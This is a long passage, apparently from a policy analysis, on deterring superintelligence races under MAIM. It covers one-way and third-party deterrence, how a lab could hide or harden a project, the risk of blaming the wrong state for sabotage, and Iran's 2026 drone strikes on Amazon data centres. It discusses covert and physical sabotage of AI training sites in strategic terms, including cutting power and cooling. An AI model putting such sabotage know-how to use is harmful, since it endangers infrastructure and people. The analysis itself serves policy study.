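The gap needn't be this wide. Chances of 70% and 60% would give the same result, because the threshold lies between them. Two states that look nearly equal could therefore have a one-way arrangement, and a modest improvement in B's hacking could make it mutual.

B could also make up for weak sabotage by threatening a separate penalty that A would suffer whether or not the sabotage worked. The expected harm to A from this penalty would have to exceed 4. For example, a threat to do 20 worth of damage would be enough if A thought B was more than 20% likely to carry it out. B therefore needs a credible way to hurt A, but it doesn't need to match A's ability to sabotage AI projects.

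### The missing assurance

The calculation for B leaves out what happens after B complies. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will prevent the shot. Every deterrent threat needs this assurance, because B has little reason to comply if it expects to suffer anyway.

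B needs assurance that A won't sabotage a project that stays within the line. It also needs assurance that A won't use the time B spends complying to build a superintelligence and dominate B with it. In the version of MAIM that Delaney describes as a recommendation, the United States and China increase their AI capabilities slowly and safely together, each under threat from the other, so neither falls behind by complying. Under one-way deterrence, B falls further behind every month that it complies.

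This changes B's potential gain from racing, because success would also save it from A. The table keeps A's chance of successful sabotage at 90% and B's extra loss from sabotage at 5.

| What B expects if it holds back | Value to B of racing successfully | Chance of sabotage needed to deter B | Is A's 90% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A also holds back | 10 | More than 67% | Yes |
| A races, but will probably treat B tolerably | 40 | More than 89% | Barely |
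| A races and will dominate B | 100 | More than 95% | No |

The break-even value is 45. If success is worth more than that to B, it races even though it expects to fail nine times in ten. The extra loss from sabotage may shrink as well, because a state that expects domination has less to lose. If that loss fell from 5 to 2, B would race once success was worth more than 18.

A therefore has to be better at sabotage to deter B if it keeps racing than if it accepts the line too. Sabotage that worked 70% of the time would deter B if B could be sure that A accepted the line, but even a 90% success rate may not be enough if A insists on racing.

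A might try to reassure B without giving up anything, but it would face the problems that Patell and Guest describe. Doubt about the technology might reassure B more. CNAS argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable. If B's government believed this, it would see less danger in holding back.

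If A held the same belief, its threat would be less credible, since A would be unlikely to risk a war over a technology it didn't think decisive. One-way deterrence is easiest to sustain when the enforcer thinks superintelligence would be decisive and the deterred state thinks it wouldn't. Judging by their public statements, American and Chinese leaders now differ in roughly this way.

### What the deterred state can do besides comply

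B can stay just inside the line while it collects chips, trains researchers and improves its software. It gives up little by doing this and can still cross the line quickly later. It can also try to escape enforcement by hiding, dispersing or hardening its project, or it can threaten retaliation elsewhere.

*Hiding* the hardware is difficult. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, notes that training an AI model can take more than 100,000 specialised processors, and that a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. A site of that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Running a finished model still takes a lot of power, about half as much as the training facility. But even if B couldn't hide a data centre, it might hide what the data centre was doing, because a recursion could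 run in an ordinary commercial one among customers' work.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would run into many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory in a major war hard. Leaders who accept this should have little incentive to keep secrets or race headlong, and preventive conflict should be unlikely. But one-way enforcement gives B a reason to hide even if it doesn't believe AGI would bring decisive victory, because A may attack whatever it can find. Hiding also removes evidence B could use to show it was complying, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

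*Dispersal* helps only if the remaining sites can carry on after A hits the others. Suppose B runs four copies of its project in different places, any one of which could finish the work, and A has an independent 90% chance of disabling each. A's chance of stopping all four is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, which is just too low to deter B in the original example. But four complete copies need four times the computing power, which would be much harder for China to supply than for the United States, since China has perhaps a seventh or a ninth of the American total. Dividing a single training run among four sites takes less computing power, but damage to any one of them might then hold up the whole run.

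*Hardening* means protecting the project so well that covert sabotage usually fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that this would leave missile attack as the only remaining threat. Deterrence by a one-way enforcer would then depend on its willingness to attack openly rather than its skill at sabotage. Suppose hardening cuts A's chance of success by covert means from 90% to 50%. If covert sabotage fails, A can bomb the site, which would work 90% of the time. To reach the 67% threshold, B must think A at least 37% likely to order the bombing, which is a high probability for an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

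B might therefore harden its project enough that A would have to attack it openly, even if the project remained vulnerable. B would have to finish the hardening before A noticed, or survive A's attacks while the work was under way.

The enforcer can also harden its own project. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem for the United States, partly so that an attack wouldn't disrupt American progress. They present this as a way to deter conflict, and it would make an early Chinese attack less attractive. But if only the United States did it, China would have less chance of stopping an American project, and mutual deterrence could become one-way without anyone choosing it.

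*Retaliation elsewhere* is an option for a state that can't reach the enforcer's AI project but can hurt the enforcer in other ways. Iran did something like this in 2026. The Intercept (2026) reports that within days of a joint American and Israeli bombardment beginning, Iran launched drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* counts three sites. The strikes disrupted apps and banking, and Amazon urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East. According to The Washington Times (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards also reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

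Iran was far weaker than its attackers but could still hit valuable American property in countries within its range, which were easier to strike than the United States. The threat of such strikes had not prevented the war, and the data centres Iran hit were commercial cloud facilities, not the sites of an American race for superintelligence. China could do much more. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronics and weapons require, and it could attack American networks or bases. Even an American government that felt sure it could disable a Chinese project would have to consider how China would retaliate.

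### How much time the enforcer has

A has to detect a recursion and disable it within B's breakout time. Suppose A needs two months to notice a recursion, one month to agree on a response and one month to carry it out. If B's breakout time is a year, A has eight months to spare, which it could use for warnings, talks or a small act of sabotage. If B's breakout time is three months, A has to attack before B crosses the line or draw the line earlier, for example at a certain size of data centre.

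Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran faced a similar choice. The agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. That would give inspectors time to detect an attempt to build one and governments time to respond. But Iran had to give up equipment it could have used for civilian purposes.

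An earlier line would also require B to give up part of its ordinary AI industry while A kept all of its own, which would make racing look better to B by comparison. Hiding and hardening make this worse by pushing A towards an earlier line or an earlier attack, because hiding lengthens the time A needs to notice and hardening lengthens the time it needs to act.

Unequal computing power also affects breakout time. A state with less computing power would probably take longer to get from a recursion to superintelligence, which would give its rival more time to intervene. The United States might have a year to stop a Chinese project while China had only a few months to stop an American one, even if the two countries' spies and hackers were equally good.

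A also has to hold B back until its own project is finished. If A expects that to take two years and each successful attack sets B back six months, A may have to attack four times. With a 90% chance of success each time, the chance that all four attacks succeed is again only 66%, and B would learn from each one. A may therefore be confident that its next attack will work and still be unlikely to hold B back for the full two years.

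### The proposal to prepare strikes on Chinese data centres

In September 2026, news outlets reported that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted the United States to be ready to attack Chinese data centres. The source was *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27 by CNAS, where Stokes is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program.

The report assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, but doesn't predict that it is coming. Its recommendation on stopping China from developing AGI is more cautious than the headlines. It asks the government to conduct a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to do so. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. None of its nine recommendations asks the United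 States to stop short of AGI, so any red line that the United States enforced on this basis would apply only to China.

In the press article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Stokes imagines the United States as a "laggard state" behind China that could sabotage Chinese systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins also quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling such bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

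WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report, adds that American intelligence agencies would define criteria for recognising a Chinese breakthrough, and that Washington would have to be ready to destroy the infrastructure if one was near. That amounts to choosing a red line, but the line could deter China only if the United States told China where it was, and an internal planning exercise wouldn't do that.

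RAND already runs similar exercises in a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants play a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Officials can learn from these games which decisions they would find hard, but not how Beijing would respond to a real attack.

William Hartung, who studies weapons policy for the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, responded to the proposal to strike Chinese data centres by warning of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reports that he called it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. WinFuture says that Chinese state media compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism, and feared that discussing them in Washington would harden attitudes there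 when the two countries needed to talk. The 华侨网 commentary, published on a Chinese-language news site, accepts that a think-tank report isn't American policy but says that airing the idea poisons the atmosphere.

Hartung's point about future use is the most serious for deterrence. A data centre that could train a dangerous system can also run a bank's software, so an attacker would have to act on a guess about how it would be used. Stokes seems aware of this difficulty. According to 华侨网, Stokes told an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an attack. The report also concedes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technical secrets.

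Bombing the data centre would also conflict with secretly copying the Chinese system, because it would cut off the United States' source. If China had already finished the system, bombing might destroy the machines but leave copies elsewhere. A strike would be most effective before the breakthrough, when the evidence for it would be weakest.

China's government had already objected to preparations on a smaller scale. In March 2026 a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies' help with automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids and other sensitive networks. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). An attack on a data centre's power supply could also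 black out a city, and Beijing might see an American attempt to enforce a line on AI as the start of a wider war.

### What the nuclear precedents show

Hendrycks and Khoja think the effort to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons is a closer precedent for MAIM than the Cold War standoff. It is a better precedent for one-way deterrence, because the states enforcing the line already had nuclear weapons and kept them, as in earlier cases.

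| Case | What the attack hit | Delay | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | Nothing | None | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor near Baghdad | Disputed | Built up a larger, secret programme |
| Iran, Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | Estimates run from almost none to about two years | Replaced the machines and enriched more uranium |
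| Iran, June 2025 | Nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | American estimates ran from a few months to two years | Fired missiles and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The Kennedy administration considered air strikes and covert sabotage against China's nuclear programme, possibly with help from Taiwan. In July 1963 its envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test than strike without provocation. American intelligence had just judged a test before the end of the year unlikely, but China tested a bomb on October 16.

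The case involves the two countries that matter most in AI. Under Johnson, the United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. For a threat to bomb Chinese data centres to be credible today, Beijing would have to believe that the United States would take a risk against a nuclear-armed China that it refused to take before China had nuclear weapons. But Johnson's advisers thought they could live with a Chinese bomb. An American president who expected a Chinese superintelligence to end American independence might accept the risk.

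In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, before it began operating. Israel, which most experts believe already had nuclear weapons, was enforcing a line it had never accepted for itself. The UN Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not strike back directly, and France never rebuilt the reactor.

The raid closed off that route to a bomb, but its effect on the whole programme is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined secret effort. That effort turned to uranium enrichment and eventually employed thousands of people. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when war and inspections ended the programme. Israel's defenders can fairly say that Iraq might have had one if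 the reactor had survived.

A Chinese AI project would be harder to stop in this way. Iraq depended on one imported reactor, while China has many data centres, makes some of its own chips and can retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is easier to imagine China responding as Iraq did. A government half-committed to a visible programme could commit fully to a hidden one.

Most experts attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks, and many analysts saw those attacks partly as retaliation.

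The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges is the nearest precedent for the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on, and it didn't start a war. But the attackers had years to prepare, and Iran's programme moved slowly enough for a modest delay to be useful, whereas an intelligence recursion might be over in months. The centrifuges were also fragile machines that broke when they spun at the wrong speed, while an AI developer can often restore a saved copy of its model.

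Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with bunker-busting bombs and cruise missiles. The attacks damaged the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire. It then responded to the attacks by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. About eight months later, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

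Iran's experience is relevant to the missing assurance. In March 2025 American intelligence publicly assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran had gone much further than a civilian programme required, and inspectors had serious complaints about its secrecy, but it had stopped short of a weapon. Its enemies attacked it anyway, while nobody has bombed the nuclear sites of North Korea, which did build weapons. A Chinese official could conclude that stopping just below an American red line would be the most dangerous choice.

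The comparison between Iran and China is weakest on retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel had already damaged its air defences, so the attackers could bomb for days and expect to survive Iran's response. China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an American president might be unwilling to order more than one overt strike.

A delay may also be worth more in an AI race. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons in all of these cases, and to succeed they had to prevent a rival from ever getting them. A state building superintelligence might need to hold its rival back only until its own project succeeded, so a two-year delay might be enough to win, though it would be a poor result for permanent prevention. That makes one-way enforcement more tempting for the enforcer and gives the deterred state more reason to fight over a delay that Iran or Iraq could wait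 out.

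## A third state with little AI of its own as the deterrer

Some states that might enforce a red line have no AI project for others to threaten, unlike a one-way enforcer that is itself racing towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state can expect others to disable its AI project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". If so, deterrence depends on more than two governments. Russia could disable an American data centre even if the United States had fully satisfied China.

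A *third-party deterrer* is a state outside the leading pair that enforces a red line on one or both of them. The MAIM papers mention such states only in passing, so most of the reasoning here is inference. The numbers in the examples are illustrative.

### Why Russia might act

Russia is the usual example. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that it might choose preventive war as a last resort. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 *Time* essay that accompanied the original MAIM paper, predicts that Vladimir Putin will threaten sabotage if the United States gets close to superintelligence, since he "has little chance of obtaining the technology first".

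Each of these is a sentence or two about incentives, and two of the three come from MAIM's proponents. None includes evidence of what Russian officials believe, and Putin's own remarks are hard to interpret. He said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. After he gave a speech on November 26, 2026, news outlets disagreed about whether he still thought so. Infox reported that he repeated the warning and reminded the audience he had made it years before. RBC, a Russian business outlet, reported that he had revised it and now said that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems work together. A government that expected the leader in AI to rule the world would have a strong motive for sabotage, much stronger than if it held the revised view.

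### What Russia can build

The evidence suggests that Russia lags behind many other countries in AI, although Putin claimed a week before that speech that it had a global advantage, according to the state broadcaster RT. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* cites a 2024 Stanford ranking that put Russia 28th of 36 countries. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists for widening the gap, and describes GigaChat, the best-known Russian model, as a niche product for the domestic market.

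Chips are Russia's tightest constraint. Its recorded imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, though the Atlantic Council notes that this leaves out some shipments through third countries. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* reports that these grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that Russia's own AI accelerators aren't due until about 2029 or 2030. The British group KCSI puts China's chip production at 13 times Russia's and US production at 33 times Russia's.

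Russia has mostly stopped trying to compete at the frontier. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia adapts open-weight models, including China's Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. Russia plans to reach one exaflop of computing power by 2030. That would take about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips at the precision common in AI training, or 15,000 to 30,000 at the higher precision used for scientific supercomputers. Smugglers alone may have brought China many times as much computing power.

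Copying therefore offers Russia even less protection than it offers China, since Russia could run few copies of a stolen or downloaded model.

### What Russia can damage

Sabotage takes far less computing power than building a frontier model, and Russia has a long record of it. The American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, and for NotPetya, malware that spread in 2017 from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. They blame Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds operation, in which hackers got into the networks of American government agencies through a routine software update and stayed hidden for months.

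An attack on an AI laboratory would need to combine the enormous damage of NotPetya, which was poorly targeted, with the quiet access achieved in SolarWinds. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that even well-resourced states can do this reliably, since wars involving the leading cyber powers have produced rather few cyberattacks with a large effect. That judgement dates from 2025, and the tools have improved since. A state with no frontier model of its own can now download one that is only months behind the best at cyber tasks. Chinese companies' open-weight releases may therefore help Russia more with sabotaging AI projects than with building its own.

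Russia also has recent experience of physical sabotage. Western officials accuse it of sending incendiary parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in 2024, which Moscow denies. British courts have convicted several men over a fire at a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had recruited the ringleader online. His recruitment resembles Delaney's scenario of China hiring American criminals. A guarded training cluster is much harder to burn than a warehouse, but the substations and fibre-optic cables that serve it may not be much harder to reach.

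Russia also has about 4,300 nuclear warheads, somewhat more than the United States has in its military stockpile. It is unlikely to use them against a data centre, but they make it dangerous to punish Russia for using other means.

### A deterrer with no AI project to lose

The United States could warn China that it would answer sabotage with sabotage, and China would then have to risk its own AI project to attack an American one. The same warning would do less to deter Russia, which has little AI of its own to lose. Suppose that delaying an American project is worth 20 to either country, and that American retaliation in kind would work 80% of the time. If China's AI project is worth 30 to it, China expects to lose 24 from retaliation, which is more than it would gain, so it holds back. If Russia's is worth 2, Russia expects to lose only 1.6 and attacks.

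The United States would have to threaten something else, such as Russian banks, oil exports or military bases. To deter Russia in this example, that threat must add more than 18.4 in expected harm. A threat to do 60 in harm would be enough if Russia thought the United States was at least 31% likely to carry it out. But Western governments have already imposed many of the sanctions they might have threatened, and an attack on Russian territory could start a nuclear war. So Russia's threat against an American AI project may be more credible than China's, because Russia has less to fear from retaliation.

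Russia also has less to offer. China could limit its own AI work in exchange for an American slowdown, but Russia has no comparable programme to limit. It could promise only to stop its attacks, and American leaders might see such a deal as giving in to blackmail.

Russia would also gain less from a deal than China would. If the United States and China slowed down together, China would keep pace with the United States and have a share in whatever they eventually built, while Russia would eventually face two countries with very powerful AI. Suppose that in an unrestrained race, China and Russia each have a 50% chance of falling under a rival's domination if humans keep control of AI. A joint slowdown cuts that chance to 10% for China but only to 40% for Russia. The table shows each country's chance of escaping both domination and a loss of control.

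| Chance of losing control of AI | China's chance of escaping both | Russia's chance of escaping both |
|---|---|---|
| None, with or without a slowdown | Rises from 50% to 90% | Rises from 50% to 60% |
| 20% in a race, 5% in a slowdown | Rises from 40% to 86% | Rises from 40% to 57% |
| 50% in a race, 10% in a slowdown | Rises from 25% to 81% | Rises from 25% to 54% |

A slowdown improves Russia's chances by 10 percentage points if Russia fears only domination, and by 29 points if it thinks an unrestrained race would lead to a loss of control half the time. A Russian government that took loss of control seriously would have good reason to want a careful slowdown. One that cared only about American or Chinese power would want AI stopped altogether, or a share in it.

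Delay is also worth less to a state that can't use the time to catch up. A Russian attack that delayed only the American project could put China in the lead. Russia would then face the prospect of a Chinese superintelligence instead of an American one. It would gain only if it preferred to live under Chinese power, or if it could keep the two countries so evenly matched that neither dominated. To stop superintelligence altogether, it would have to keep sabotaging both countries' projects.

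Whether the United States and China comply also depends on whether the third party treats them alike. A threat that would deter Washington if it trusted Beijing to hold back may fail if Washington expects Beijing to press ahead and win. Russia could make up for some of that missing trust if Washington believed it would stop a Chinese project as readily as an American one. But if Washington expected Russia to attack only American projects, complying would mean letting China win, and the threat would fail.

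Russia would find it hard to look impartial or to threaten China's data centres, because it needs Chinese chips. The Atlantic Council reports that in May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat, was looking for Chinese chips to run the model.

### The arithmetic of several deterrers

Russia may not be the only such state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage as a threat that countries in general might make, out of fear of a rival's advantage or a misaligned AI. Each additional deterrer makes a real breach of the red line less likely to go unnoticed, but also raises the chance that somebody attacks a harmless project.

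Suppose each state has a 5% chance per year of mistaking permitted work for a breach, and a 30% chance of missing a real one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* states raises a false alarm in a given year is 1 − 0.95<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance that all *N* miss a real breach is 0.3<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Number of deterrers | At least one false alarm in a year | All miss a real breach |
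|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% |

Here, a second deterrer cuts the chance of missing a breach by 21 percentage points and raises the chance of a false alarm by only about 5 points. The fourth and fifth together cut the chance of a miss by less than 3 points and raise the chance of a false alarm by more than 8 points. If a real breach happens one year in ten, and missing it is ten times as bad as attacking by mistake, expected harm is lowest with three deterrers. With five deterrers, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 72%.

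Several states can also deter a builder together when none of them could do it alone. In the original example, sabotage had to be more than 67% likely to work to deter the builder. If two states each have an independent 60% chance of disabling the project, neither is enough alone, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%.

These figures change if the states share information or rely on the same evidence. If all five always reach the same judgement, they perform the same as one state, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of a miss. If they judge alike half the time and independently otherwise, five states raise a false alarm about 14% of the time, and two states miss a breach about 20% of the time instead of 9%.

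Misses and false alarms needn't be equally correlated across deterrers. A laboratory that hides a recursion among ordinary commercial computing may fool every foreign intelligence service at once. False alarms may depend more on each government's fears and the quality of its analysts, which differ between countries. In the worst combination, where misses are fully shared and false alarms are independent, at least one of five deterrers would raise a false alarm 23% of the time, yet all five would miss 30% of real breaches, the same share as a single deterrer.

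### The most fearful state sets the line

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg study a more general version of this problem. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and releases them, which lowers the temperature for everybody. The *unilateralist's curse* is that when several agents can each act alone, the group acts whenever its most enthusiastic member wants to, so it acts too often.

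In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If an agent has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *N* agents takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

which is the formula for false alarms above. Suppose the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error, which in the model is one standard deviation. A single agent will then take it about 16% of the time. With four agents the chance is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. No individual agent needs to be biased or selfish for this to happen.

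Under MAIM, the state most eager to launch a maiming attack is the one most frightened of the project. Suppose AI projects are scored from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, and five states would attack at scores of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. A developer who wants to avoid attack has to stay below 60, even though the average threshold is 75. If a sixth state would attack at 40, the effective red line drops to 40, whatever the United States and China have agreed. Only states able and willing to attack count, so the spread of better hacking tools to more countries could lower the line even if no government became more fearful.

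Hendrycks and colleagues see part of this danger, and want to keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremist factions because MAIM requires rational actors. Chip controls limit who can build a dangerous AI, but a state doesn't need advanced chips to cut a power line or send a drone.

*Against racing to AGI* raises a related worry, quoting a remark from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". Deterrence works only if all the important decision-makers understand it. Each new deterrer adds a government that may not have followed the talks where the others clarified the line.

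Bostrom and colleagues suggest two main ways for the agents themselves to reduce the curse. They can share data and reasoning, which might remove the disagreement, or each can ask what it should conclude from the others' inaction. A state about to attack would have to consider that the other capable states might have looked at the same project and judged it harmless. In their worked example, when there are two agents, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation of the error. With four agents, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

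Neither remedy suits rival intelligence services very well. Sharing evidence can expose the spy or hacked device that supplied it, and it leaves the states more likely to make the same errors. Russia may also learn little from other states' inaction, because Britain might leave an American project alone out of loyalty, and China out of fear of retaliation, even if both thought the project dangerous. More fundamentally, the model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the group. Russia might attack a project it considered safe because it wanted a weaker United States, and pointing out that others disagreed would not change its mind.

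Builders face a similar curse, because if several companies or countries can start a recursion, the most optimistic of them decides when it happens. If some builders are reckless, having a few nervous saboteurs might make the world safer, provided the projects they stop are more dangerous than the conflicts they cause.

### Blaming the wrong superpower

Suppose an American training run fails and investigators find signs of tampering. China has the clearest motive and the best-known ability, so American officials may suspect China first, even if Russia was responsible. If the United States retaliates against a Chinese project, Russia will have slowed both leaders with one attack. China, which may have kept to every understanding, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked assault. Cold War strategists worried about a similar possibility, *catalytic war*, in which a third country draws two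 nuclear powers into fighting each other.

Russia has already tried to pass off a cyberattack as someone else's. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its code seemed to link it to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had forged the strongest evidence for that link, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

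Investigators saw through the forgery fairly quickly, which is some reassurance. But once they know forgery is possible, they have to doubt genuine evidence as well. Suppose American analysts start out 60% sure that China attacked and 40% sure that Russia did. They then find Chinese-looking code, which they would expect in 80% of Chinese attacks. If they think Russia would plant such code 10% of the time, they become 92% sure it was China. If they think Russia would plant it half the time, they become only 71% sure. A president would have to decide whether 71% was enough to retaliate against a nuclear power, perhaps while a recursion was under way.

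A third party may cause this confusion without intending to. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so an attack can look like an ordinary failure. But a government that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, and they are right about the decision to begin a project. An American official deciding whether to spend $100 billion on a recursion needs to know how likely it is to fail, not who would cause the failure. Having several possible saboteurs makes the threat stronger, and they are harder to scare off if they are anonymous.

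The reply works less well once an attack has happened. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim doesn't know whose line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with. If the United States has respected China's line and is attacked anyway, it may conclude that Chinese assurances are worthless and stop complying. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states must know each other's readiness to attack, so that nobody misreads a maiming attack and escalates needlessly. The victim is more likely to blame the wrong state when five states are involved than when only two are.

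A third party could avoid the confusion by privately admitting what it had done. It would then lose the protection of secrecy, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe the confession. China would have a strong reason to encourage Russia to confess, even if China were responsible.

### What Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres show

Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres show what a country with little AI of its own can disable. The strikes began on March 1, 2026, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, the day after American and Israeli attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's technology sector had boomed in the 2010s until, as Kiselev describes, members of the elite took over the successful companies.

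Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes Amazon's confirmation that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. Amazon separates these zones so that the others can keep running if one fails.

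The effects lasted much longer than the attack. Amazon's Bahrain region went completely offline in April after further damage. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a cruise-missile strike on Amazon's main site there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). On September 15 Amazon said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its zones in the Emirates, though most customers had already moved elsewhere. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

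A state doesn't need advanced AI, or even very accurate weapons, to put a commercial data centre out of action for more than six months. An attacker can shut a facility down by destroying some of its cooling equipment, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that AI hardware is fragile. Iran's attacks also count against the idea that ordinary redundancy would protect a project, because Amazon had designed its system to withstand the loss of one zone and Iran damaged several.

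The attacks are weaker evidence of what Russia or China could reach, because Amazon's Gulf sites are a short flight from Iran, while most of the largest American data centres are thousands of kilometres from any hostile territory. But distance may offer less protection than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to attack bombers on air bases deep inside the country. Russia could try something similar in the United States, though unlike Ukraine it would be attacking a country it was not already at war with.

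The attacks are poor evidence about deterrence. Iran was retaliating in a war and had not set a red line for anyone's AI. Its Fars news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site to identify the role such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. As Kahn notes, the American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted that computing. The United States did not slow its AI development in response.

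The war may have deterred investors. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN, reports that the company still hadn't signed a lease by September. OpenAI has not explained why, and the war may be only one reason. The Emirates is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Developers can continue building under threat by moving a project out of range or burying it.

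## A coalition or treaty as the deterrer

A state that enforces a red line alone has to bear any retaliation alone, and it may seem to be helping one superpower against the other. A group of states could share the cost and hold the United States and China to the same published rule. There are three main versions of this idea:

- *Middle powers*, meaning influential countries other than the two superpowers, could form a coalition to deter both.
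- The United States and China could lead a treaty that deters outsiders from building superintelligence.
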